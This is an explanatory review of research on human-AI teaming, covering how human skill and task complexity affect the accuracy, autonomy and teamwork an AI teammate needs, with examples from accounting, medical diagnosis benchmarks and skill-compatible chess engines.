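# How human skill and task complexity shape what an autonomous AI teammate must be able to do

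## What do "teammate", "skill" and "complexity" mean here?

An autonomous AI teammate is an AI agent that holds its own role in a team, acts without step-by-step commands and depends on the human members to reach a shared goal. Researchers have thought about machines this way since at least the 1990s. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies with human participants in video games, aviation, defence, emergency response and healthcare, plus a large group tied to no single industry.

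The abilities an AI teammate needs depend on its human partners and the work. An agent that helps a first-year accountant close the monthly books may only slow down the head of the department, and one that can handle a single tax return may be unable to handle a merger. Being more exact takes care, because researchers use "teammate", "skill" and "complexity" loosely, and two studies that seem to disagree may mean different things by these words.

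### Teammates and tools

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference between a tool and a teammate with the example of a pilot. She readily trusts her life to the autopilot, but she would probably refuse to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of her human wingman. Although both machines make sophisticated decisions, the autopilot does one predictable job that she can check, while the drone has to work out for itself when she needs help and what to do about it. Engineers call the autopilot automation because it does what its designers programmed, in the conditions they foresaw. In this literature, autonomy means that the machine has some authority over its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not plan for.

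A teammate needs more than autonomy, since a warehouse cart can choose its own routes without having a partner. Lyons and colleagues set five requirements for a human-autonomy team: the machine has the capability and authority to act, it communicates, it conveys what it intends to do, it shares a mental model of the work with the people (who does what, who is good at what, what is going on), and the machine and the people depend on each other.

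That last condition, interdependence, mostly determines what counts as a teammate. The US National Academies' 2022 chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written mainly with military work in mind, relies on it. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them is a member of the team. People who each report to an officer and receive orders separately are not a team either. A team needs common goals, assigned roles and members whose work depends on each other's. A human-AI team is then one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to coordinate to get the job done.

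The committee reports an objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argued in 2021 that calling AI a "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver and will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it plain that the machine serves human goals and that people stay in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of being good teammates, but kept the word because it describes what designers should aim for. It denied that calling a machine a teammate gives it equal authority, pointing out that the military has long worked with animals. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI cannot take full responsibility for a decision, so somebody else in the team has to, and better engineering may not change this. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third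 of those who worked with "intelligent" technology saw it as a teammate.

Human-AI teaming also has no agreed definition. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, mapped the recent literature and found that most publications treat the term as self-explanatory. They define teaming as a process in which roles shift as the work goes on, and they include shared awareness and trust in the definition. This describes a good team fairly well, but it is awkward for testing because a human and an AI who distrust each other would not count as even a bad team. The simpler criterion of interdependence avoids this problem. It also lets us set aside Shneiderman's objection for most purposes, because whether two parties depend on each other is a fact about the work, whatever anyone calls the machine.

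### Taskwork and teamwork

Psychologists who study teams divide members' work into taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is doing one's own part of the job, such as flying an aircraft, reading a scan or writing a function. Teamwork is what members do to fit those parts together, such as telling others what they need to know, keeping track of who is doing what, and stepping in when someone falls behind.

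An experiment that Lyons and colleagues recount shows how the two can come apart. Crews of three flew a simulated drone, with one member as pilot, one as navigator and one as sensor operator. Some crews consisted of novices, some had an expert in one of the seats, and some had a software agent in one of the seats. The crews with the agent performed as well as the novice crews, and both did worse than the crews with an expert. So far this is a story about overall performance. But the crews with the agent also volunteered less information to one another, and in this simulator the effective crews are the ones that pass information along before anybody asks. A performance score would have hidden that weakness. (The agent ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition that predates today's language models, so the result says little about what current agents can do.)

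Measuring how well an agent does the task alone is therefore different from measuring how well a team does with the agent in it. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will not beat a person or an AI working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. None of these conditions concerns how good the AI is by itself. Lyons and colleagues go further and assume that the machine does its own job acceptably. That assumption makes teamwork easier to study, but designers must also make sure the machine can do its job.

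### How much the agent decides

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s for operating undersea vehicles remotely. It adopts a simpler scale for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, taken from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). That scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

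| Level | The user is | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
| 2 | a collaborator | Both plan and both do parts of the work; the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for expertise and preferences; the user can comment or pause it but may not be able to take over |
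| 4 | an approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off on a risky step |
| 5 | an observer | The agent decides everything; the user can watch |

Feng and colleagues keep the agent, its tools and the request the same at each level to show that the levels are a matter of design. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and does the data analysis themselves. When the agent reports a paywall, the user decides to skip the article. At level 3, the agent does the reading and writing, and checks with the user which strands of the literature to follow further. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its developers make it ask before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised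 if the job is narrow enough.

A teammate in the sense above belongs somewhere in the middle of this scale. An agent that only responds to commands is close to a tool, and at level 5 the person has nothing left to contribute, so the interdependence is gone. The level can also change over time and differ from one function to another, which the glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls "flexible autonomy".

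Two traps await anyone who reads across this literature. One is that the labels clash. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several scales side by side, and in one of them level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning an AI that contributes when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human, at level 3. The other trap is that some researchers use "autonomy" for an ability. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the highest task complexity at which an agent still succeeds often enough:

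Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

where SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k and H is a threshold that the user picks, say 80%. This measures what an agent can handle without help. The five-level scale describes what its developers let it do without help. A team can get into trouble when the two don't match, and in what follows "level of autonomy" has the second meaning only.

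### Four things that "skill" can mean

If an accountant working alone finds 85% of the errors in a standard set of accounts, that percentage is her absolute skill at the task. Her skill relative to an AI teammate also depends on the AI. She is the stronger partner if the agent finds 70% of the errors, and the weaker one if a newer model finds 95%. Her relative skill can therefore change with every new model, even if her own ability stays the same.

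Her 85% is also an average. She may be excellent on payroll and close to a beginner on foreign currency, so she should overrule the agent on some entries and defer to it on others. This is task-specific expertise, and you can't infer it from a job title or years in the profession.

Users also differ in their experience with the agent itself. Feng and colleagues note that users who know an agent's strengths and weaknesses can decide which parts of a job to hand over, and that learning to delegate well may take a while. A mediocre accountant who has worked with the same agent for a year may know better which of its outputs to double-check than a brilliant accountant who is new to it.

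Studies can easily confuse different kinds of skill. Lyons and colleagues mention a classic case for teaming, in which novice chess players paired with a program have outplayed masters. The novices' absolute skill was low, but we can't tell from this result whether they were good at working with the program, or whether they added anything the program lacked. Only in that last case would the pair show complementarity, which means that a team does better than either the human or the AI alone.

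### Complexity and difficulty

The standard account of task complexity comes from the organisational psychologist Robert Wood. His 1986 paper *Task complexity* describes any task by its products, the acts it requires and the information cues a person must use to perform those acts. It derives three dimensions of complexity from these components.

Component complexity is roughly the number of distinct steps in a task. Packing a box from a list of forty items has more component complexity than packing from a list of ten, even though every step is trivial and the order hardly matters. Coordinative complexity is how strongly the steps depend on each other. Serving four dishes hot at the same moment involves few steps, but a delay in one dish disrupts the others. Dynamic complexity is how much the task changes during the work. Searchers looking for a lost hiker have to revise their plan as the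 weather changes and the hiker keeps moving.

These kinds of complexity place different demands on a team. Extra steps mostly add taskwork. Dependence among steps adds teamwork when different members do those steps, since each has to know how the others are getting on. Change makes the team's shared understanding out of date, so somebody has to notice the change and tell the rest.

Component complexity is the easiest dimension to count, but it reveals the least about teamwork. Wang and colleagues divide the logs of AI agents at work into nested steps and count the smallest ones, which lets them place tasks on a common scale. Software agents, for example, succeed less often as tasks get longer on this scale. The researchers acknowledge that the count captures component complexity and that they could not reliably estimate the other two dimensions from the task descriptions. When they used a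 language model to compare tasks from neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of cases. This supports their ordering of tasks, but only for component complexity.

*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) offers some evidence that counting a task's parts is a poor way to measure its complexity. The study looked at how 294 university students controlled four simulated systems, in which changing some variables moved others. The largest number of influences on any single output, in other words how much a person has to keep in mind at once, was a more promising indicator of complexity than the total number of variables or relationships.

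Beckmann and Goode also insist on a distinction that much research in their field blurs. Complexity belongs to the task and the situation in which someone performs it. Difficulty belongs to the person. Somebody who already knows a system can take in several cues as one familiar pattern, so a task of the same complexity becomes less difficult. The situation matters too: without a log of earlier decisions, the same control task asks more of the person. (An AI teammate is itself part of the situation, and one that keeps a good log could make its partner's task less complex.)

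The distinction matters most when researchers rate tasks by how long people take to complete them. This method is common, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses it. Wang and colleagues object that completion time mixes the demands of the task with the abilities of the people doing it. As a toy example, suppose a person's time on a task is the number of steps divided by the steps they complete per hour. Task A has 12 steps, and specialists who do 6 an hour finish it in 2 hours. Task B has 6 steps, and beginners who do 2 an hour need 3 hours. Rated by completion time, B is the bigger task, even though A has twice as many steps.

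Having the same people do both tasks would fix the toy example, because either group takes twice as long over A, but it may not work for real tasks, because expertise is specific and there may be no group equally practised at tax returns and debugging. Completion times are a good measure of difficulty for a named group of people, but they can't be used to measure complexity in a study of how skill and complexity interact. If tasks are rated as complex partly because the people who did them were slow, then a finding that AI helps unskilled people most on "complex" tasks is partly a result of how the tasks were rated.

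### Four kinds of requirement

A requirement is a testable statement of what the agent must do, for a stated range of partners and tasks. An example is "With first-year accountants, on accounts of up to 200 entries, the team must find at least 95% of the errors." "The agent must be helpful" is too vague to test. Designers can derive requirements in several ways, including interdependence analysis, which lists what each team member needs from the others. Requirements fall into four kinds.

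Accuracy comes first because it is the easiest to measure and because how much is enough depends on how accurate the partner already is.

A partner must also be able to follow the parts of an agent's behaviour that their own next move depends on. Agents that learn by trial and error can play very well but behave strangely. Lyons and colleagues mention a Pac-Man agent that ignored food right next to it and moved towards a hostile ghost, which nobody watching could have predicted. Strange behaviour does not always prevent teamwork. In a cooperative shooting game, the learned agents made their spaceships spin as they flew, for no reason a human could see, but their human partners could still work with them.

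Adaptation and communication make up another kind. A beginner may need an explanation that would waste an expert's time, so the agent has to find out which it is working with and provide the information that person lacks when they can use it. Lyons and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021 and found little research on algorithms that could recognise a human partner's shortcomings and offer help.

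The last kind of requirement concerns the agent's level of autonomy. More autonomy is not always better, even for a very good agent. For example, the requirement "Ask before posting any entry above $10,000" protects the company if the person asked can tell a good entry from a bad one. Otherwise, it only interrupts them.

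## How accurate must the AI be, given how accurate the human is?

Suppose an AI labels every entry in a set of accounts as correct or wrong, and an accountant either accepts each label or checks the entry herself. How accurate the AI must be depends on how often she would be right when she checks, how much effort a check takes and how serious a mistake would be. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents a model built from these quantities. The model covers one simple kind of team, in which the person makes every final decision and never combines the AI's judgment with their own.

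### When it pays to accept the AI's answer

In the model, a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β, which is at least 1. Solving a case herself costs the person λ in time and effort, whether or not she gets it right. That gives four possible payoffs:

| | The decision is right | The decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| She solves the case herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

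Let a be the probability that she is right when she solves a case herself, and p the AI's confidence in its answer. The model assumes that she takes p at face value, as the true chance that the answer is right. Accepting is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

and solving the case herself is worth

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

A rational person accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

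accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

If checking took no effort, the human would accept only answers at least as reliable as her own. Because checking does take effort, it can be rational for her to accept an answer from an AI that is less reliable than she is. As mistakes become more serious, the minimum reliability she should accept rises towards her own accuracy, a, because the effort of checking becomes small relative to the harm a mistake would do.

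With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the confidence a person should require from the AI before accepting its answer is 25 percentage points below her own accuracy. That is 55% if she is right 80% of the time, 65% if she is right 90% of the time and 75% if she never errs. For the person who never errs, it rises to about 92% at β = 5. A λ of 0.5 is high, since it means the effort of finding a right answer uses up half its value. At λ = 0.05 and β = 1, the person who is right 80% of the time should require 77.5% confidence.

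The AI's average accuracy does not appear in the rule. What counts is how reliable the AI is on the cases where she accepts its answer, and her own skill decides which cases those are. Take two AIs that both report their confidence honestly. The first is 80% reliable on every entry. The second is 95% reliable on half the entries and 55% on the rest, so it averages only 75%. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the average payoff per entry is:

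| The person's accuracy | Alone | With the steady AI (80%) | With the uneven AI (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The weaker accountant should prefer the more accurate AI, but the perfect accountant should prefer the less accurate one because she can take its 95% answers and do the other half herself. Chess has real examples of agents that are weaker alone but better in a team.

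### Training an AI for the team

Bansal and colleagues tested whether training could produce such an AI. They used two synthetic datasets and four real ones, which covered reoffending, deaths in hospital and two kinds of credit risk. They first trained classifiers in the usual way, to predict as well as possible, and then trained them further to maximise the team's payoff under the model. They simulated the human using only an accuracy a and the acceptance rule.

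For the simpler of their two types of classifier, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the extra training raised the team's expected utility by these amounts:

| Dataset | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.013 |
| German credit | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC) | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Reoffending | 0.073 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.079 |
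| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.324 | 0.248 | 0.102 |

The gain from training was largest with the least accurate human on every dataset, because that human accepts more of the AI's answers and so benefits from more of its improvements. The training often made the AI less accurate overall. On Scenario1, which the researchers built to illustrate their point, the AI's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69% with a perfect human, but the team's expected utility rose. The classifier became less accurate on cases the human would solve anyway, and more accurate and more confident on others.

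Measured by expected utility, the perfect human did worse with either ordinary classifier than she did working alone, where she scores 1 − λ = 0.5. With the FICO classifier, which was 73% accurate, the team scored 0.487. With the reoffending classifier, which was 67% accurate, it scored 0.485. The extra training raised both teams to exactly 0.5. On FICO, it did so by making the classifier unsure about every case, so the human ignored it.

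That result depends on the measure, though. The study's "expected utility" is calculated from the probability the AI assigned to the right answer. If an AI is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, and the human accepts all its answers, the team actually earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case at β = 1. The study's measure instead scores each right answer as 0.6 and each wrong one as −0.6, which averages 0.36. A perfect human working alone earns 0.5, so this AI improves on the human in actual earnings but falls short on the study's measure.

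Bansal and colleagues also reported the teams' actual payoffs, which they call empirical utility. The perfect human earned 0.575 with the ordinary FICO classifier and 0.52 with the ordinary reoffending classifier, compared with 0.5 alone. The extra training brought both payoffs back down to 0.5. It lowered the actual payoff on all four real datasets.

The researchers discuss this mismatch and leave it unsolved. They also reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff. On the real datasets, the best one they found beat ordinary training by at most 0.007. The claim that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate is mathematically sound and holds on data built to show it, but real data gives it little support.

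In Bansal and colleagues' figures for a perfect human, raising the penalty for mistakes (β) from 1 to 5 shrank the gain on three datasets and increased it on the other three. They write, however, that the gains shrink on most datasets as the penalty rises.

The simulated human is also simpler than any real one. She is equally accurate on every case, whereas the accountant in our example may be right on 95% of payroll entries and 65% of foreign-currency entries. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, her bar should be 0.70 for payroll and 0.40 for currency. If she handles equal numbers of each and uses a single bar based on her average accuracy, that bar is 0.55, so she would accept payroll answers she should check. Real people may also misjudge their own accuracy, or distrust a confidence score they should believe. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident answer could be dangerous in practice,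 since an AI can fail in ways nobody expected.

### How the task combines people's work

In the accept-or-solve model, only one member's answer counts in each case. Many tasks combine the members' work differently, which changes how accurate the AI must be. In his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how they combine members' work. In an additive task, the team's output is the sum of its members' contributions. In a disjunctive task, the team succeeds if its best member does. In a conjunctive task, the team does only as well as its weakest member.

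Suppose the person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| Type of task | Example | Result with a 90% AI | Result with a 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each processes 100 different entries | 170 right | 179 right |
| Disjunctive | Both look for a solution that is easy to verify | 98% solved | 99.8% solved |
| Conjunctive | Each prepares half of a filing that fails if either half is wrong | 72% succeed | 79.2% succeed |

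In the additive case, the accuracy the AI needs doesn't depend on the human's accuracy. If nobody else would have processed the AI's entries, each one is worth (1 + β)p − β on average, which is positive when the AI's accuracy p is above β/(1 + β). This threshold is 50% when a mistake loses as much value as a right answer adds, and about 83% when it loses five times as much.

Even a poor AI can help with a disjunctive task. An AI that finds the solution only 30% of the time still raises the team's success rate from 80% to 86%, provided that somebody recognises the right answer on sight. A missing bracket in a program meets this condition because the program runs once somebody fixes it, but a medical diagnosis usually doesn't. When the team can't tell which of two answers is right, its success rate depends on how well it chooses between them.

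In the conjunctive case, where the person and the AI must both be right, a person with 80% accuracy limits the team to 80%, however accurate the AI is. To reach a target success rate T with a person of accuracy a, the AI needs an accuracy of T/a. If T is 90%, the AI must be about 95% accurate when the person is 95% accurate, and about 98% accurate when the person is 92% accurate. If the person is less than 90% accurate, even a perfect AI cannot bring the team to the target.

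An AI can improve the team's accuracy more by helping the person with her half than by perfecting its own. Raising her accuracy from 80% to 90% brings the team to 81%, while perfecting the AI's half brings it only to 80%. For a team like this, requiring teamwork from the AI helps more than setting a stricter requirement for its taskwork.

### When a pair can beat both its members

Complementarity requires the person to be right on some of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 90 cases out of 100 and the person on 80. If she is also wrong on all ten cases the AI gets wrong, no way of combining their answers will get more than 90 right. If she is right on eight of those ten, a perfect way of choosing between their answers would get 98 right.

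In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kerrigan and Smyth (2022) studied how people and neural networks classified difficult images. They found that a human and a machine can differ in accuracy and still complement each other, as long as the gap stays within a limit. The more closely their confidence is correlated across images, the smaller that limit is.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience studies better than human experts, but that combining both sets of judgments, weighted by confidence, was more accurate than using the models alone. This works only if each side's confidence tracks its accuracy and the two find different cases hard.

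*Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined physicians' 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with five language models' answers to the same cases. The mixed groups outperformed single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models. The study attributes this to humans and models making different kinds of errors.

In all three of these studies, a formula combined the answers. An accountant or a doctor who has the last word must decide case by case whether to overrule the AI, and a little algebra shows how hard that becomes as the AI improves. Let p now be the AI's overall accuracy, r the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, and s the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The team's accuracy is

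p + (1 − p)r − ps

so the team beats the AI only if r/s is greater than p/(1 − p). With an AI that is right 73% of the time, she must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% the ratio is 9, and at 99% it is 99.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23).

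Human-AI combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), though summaries sometimes get this wrong. Martech Zone, a marketing site, reported that combinations do worse "than either working alone". If the law or good sense requires a human decision-maker, a company can use the comparison with people alone to judge whether the AI is worth having. If the AI could do the job by itself, the comparison with the better of the two working alone shows whether to keep the person involved.

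Combining people with an AI gave better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two of the experiments illustrate this well because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In the other, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the algebra above, the people judging reviews spoiled about four more of the AI's answers per hundred than they corrected, while those classifying birds corrected 17 more than they spoiled. The tasks also differ in other ways, so human skill may not explain the whole contrast.

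The designer Josh Clark concluded from these results that "poor performers make poor supervisors", giving the fake reviews as an example (*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, 2024). This rule of thumb fits the averages, but a supervisor needs to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Someone who solves few cases herself could still supervise well if she recognises one kind of mistake that the AI tends to make. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing such mistakes, which may be why relative skill predicts the results so well.

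The type of task also mattered. When people and AI had to make a decision, such as choosing a label or a forecast, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better on average (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but Vaccaro and colleagues could not rule out a true effect of zero for creative tasks, because only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from them. Steiner's categories may explain the difference. Co-writing a report is partly additive, because the person can keep a good paragraph and rewrite a bad one, whereas a yes-or-no decision forces the team to pick one answer.

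These are comparisons across experiments, and nobody assigned relative skill or task type at random. The experiments also predate today's models. AI now does better than people on many more tasks, so adding a person would lower accuracy in more teams, unless people have become better at supervising.

### When the AI is far ahead of its partner

Medical diagnosis may be moving into that group. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians who could consult textbooks and online references scored 36%, and those who could not scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system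 scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by the same team, describes the test, which turns each published case into a simulated encounter. The doctor or the AI starts with a few sentences about the patient and then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original case did not include, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible made-up result. Another model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same.

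In the preprint's version of MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

Under Bansal's rule, a physician who is right on 36% of such cases should accept any answer in which the AI has at least 36% confidence, even if checking takes her no effort. Asking her to approve each diagnosis would then mostly add work.

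Improving the AI's results is a more demanding test for her. Suppose she corrects its errors as often as she solves cases in general, which is optimistic because a case the AI gets wrong is probably hard for her too. The last column below shows how many of the AI's right answers she could change to wrong ones before the team did worse than the AI alone. The first row comes from an earlier study of an OpenAI model, reported in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). That study also counted diagnoses that were close to correct.

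| Cases | AI alone | Physicians alone | AI errors per 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Right answers she can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency room, OpenAI model | 67% | 55% | 33 | 18 | 27% |
| Emergency cases, MAI-DxO | 80% | 47% | 20 | 9 | 12% |
| Journal cases, MAI-DxO | 83% | 36% | 17 | 6 | 7% |

On the journal cases, a physician who overruled one in ten of the AI's correct diagnoses would make the team less accurate than the AI alone. An AI this much more accurate than the physician also has to show her which of its answers are likely to be among the 17 errors, because she has little chance of finding them unaided.

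The *Science* scores are for the AI alone and physicians alone, so they don't show how well a physician would do with MAI-DxO. The physicians also worked individually, without the specialists they might call on for such a case. Just having access to references raised their score by 14 points, so their skill in this test depended partly on the resources they had.

The simulation also leaves out much of what a doctor contributes. The Gatekeeper supplies findings from the patient's history and physical examination to anyone who asks the right question. In a real clinic, somebody has to examine the patient, notice that he is reluctant to discuss his drinking, and decide whether his account is reliable. If the AI depends on a doctor for those observations, the task is partly conjunctive, and a better diagnostic engine can't fully make up for a poor examination. The doctor would then be useful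 mainly for gathering evidence, and less for checking the diagnosis.

The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will test how well MAI-DxO sorts real patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently, so the study will again measure the AI and the doctors separately.

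## Is the strongest AI the best partner for a weaker player?

An accountant who rejects an AI's label can look at the entry afresh, but in longer tasks people often have to continue from wherever the AI leaves them. In chess, for example, an engine's recommended move may be the best one only for a player who can find the equally precise moves that must follow. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used chess to study the quality such an engine lacks, which is called skill compatibility. It is the ability of a strong agent to act so that a weaker partner can carry on well.

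### Two games for unequal partners

In both of the study's games, two teams play each other, each with a strong player and a weak one. In the first game, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it. The partners can't consult, so the strong player should leave positions that the weak one could handle if they have to make the team's next move.

The second game, hand and brain, is popular with human players. The strong partner (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the "hand") decides which knight to move and where. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a sub-optimal move because it suits his partner better.

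The weak player in most of the experiments was Maia 1100. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia family of engines to predict the moves that people at a given level would make, which ordinary engines do badly. Maia 1100 learned from the games of people rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile of its players. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. In the configuration Hamade and colleagues used, Leela plays at a superhuman rating of about 3050.

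### Three ways to build a compatible partner

The tree agent adds search to Maia, which normally picks a humanlike move without looking ahead. The search uses Maia's predictions of the next moves and Maia's estimates of who is winning, so it concentrates on continuations that a weak player might choose and needs no superhuman engine.

The look-ahead agent has a model of each of the other three players. In the coin-flip game, it considers five promising moves and simulates the next two turns after each. Either opponent may move next, and then either member of its own team, which makes four equally likely combinations. The agent uses Leela to estimate its chance of winning after each combination, and picks the move with the highest average.

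Leaving out the opponents, suppose one move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the strong partner follows it up, but only 40% if the weak one does. Another move gives 70% and 60%. Leela would choose the first, because it plans as if it will make all the later moves itself. The look-ahead agent would choose the second, which averages 65% instead of 60%. In hand and brain, the look-ahead agent works out how Maia would probably move each type of piece and names the type with the best average result.

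The self-play agent starts out as Leela. The researchers generated 10,000 games between teams that each paired Leela with Maia, then trained Leela's network further on those games. The network could then learn how much a position is worth when Maia will make some of the moves.

### Worse at chess, better in a team

Each adapted agent played with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and another Maia 1100. A win counted as one point and a draw as half, so evenly matched teams would each take 50% of the points.

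| Strong partner | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Self-play agent | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The teams with the three adapted agents all beat the team with Leela in both games, even though the last column shows that none of these agents is better than Leela at chess. The tree agent lost almost every ordinary chess game to Leela, yet its team took 60% of the points in hand and brain.

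Hamade and colleagues also tested whether Leela plays so unlike Maia that any weaker, more Maia-like partner would do better. They put Maia itself, the most similar partner possible, in the strong partner's seat, and it lost badly. In hand and brain, they also let Maia choose both the piece and the move, so that hand and brain could never disagree. That scored 40%, so Leela's corrections helped more than its disagreements with Maia hurt.

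Bansal and colleagues claimed that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate, but real data provided little support for this. The chess study supports a similar claim much more strongly, at least when the partner is an engine.

### Tricking opponents and helping partners

To find out how the adapted agents won, the researchers measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the coin-flip games with the look-ahead agent, Leela's moves lost 1.16 percentage points on average and the look-ahead agent's lost 1.37. But the Maia on the look-ahead agent's team lost only 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The agent's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but it created a 0.84-point gap in its team's favor between two copies of the same weak player.

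The agent could create that gap by helping its own Maia or by setting traps for the other one. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing a weak player's mistakes after a strong player's move with its mistakes after another weak player's move. The look-ahead agent did both. It helped its partner most when Leela made the move in between, probably because it tended to trick the opposing Maia instead when that player was next. The self-play agent tricked its opponents a little but did not clearly help its partner over the next two turns.

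The researchers then built one version of the look-ahead agent that only tried to trick and another that only tried to help. The trickster took 62.5% of the points and the helper took 57%, compared with 66.5% for the full agent. In hand and brain, the tree agent scored best even though its choice of pieces made its partner's moves slightly worse on average, so it seems to have won by making things harder for the other team.

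Most human-AI teams, such as one closing the monthly books, have no opponent to trick. For them, the 57% is the more relevant figure, and it still shows that an agent can beat a stronger one by helping its partner.

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) tried the coin-flip idea on a task without opponents. A stronger language model and a weaker one wrote solutions to school maths problems together, with a coin flip deciding which model wrote each word. Training reinforced the stronger model's behaviour only when the joint answer was right. At first, the stronger model used a special bracket notation for calculations in 99% of its answers. The weaker model didn't use this notation, and the stronger model dropped it completely within 20 training updates. When the researchers trained the stronger model the same way without the weaker partner, it kept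 the notation.

The stronger model's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33% over those 20 updates, and fell further with more training. The weaker model scored 24%. West and colleagues attribute much of the drop to their simple training method, since accuracy also fell when the stronger model trained alone, and a refined method largely prevented the drop. Both models were variants of Llama 2, which is far behind current systems, and dropping one kind of notation is a modest change. The study also didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to follow.

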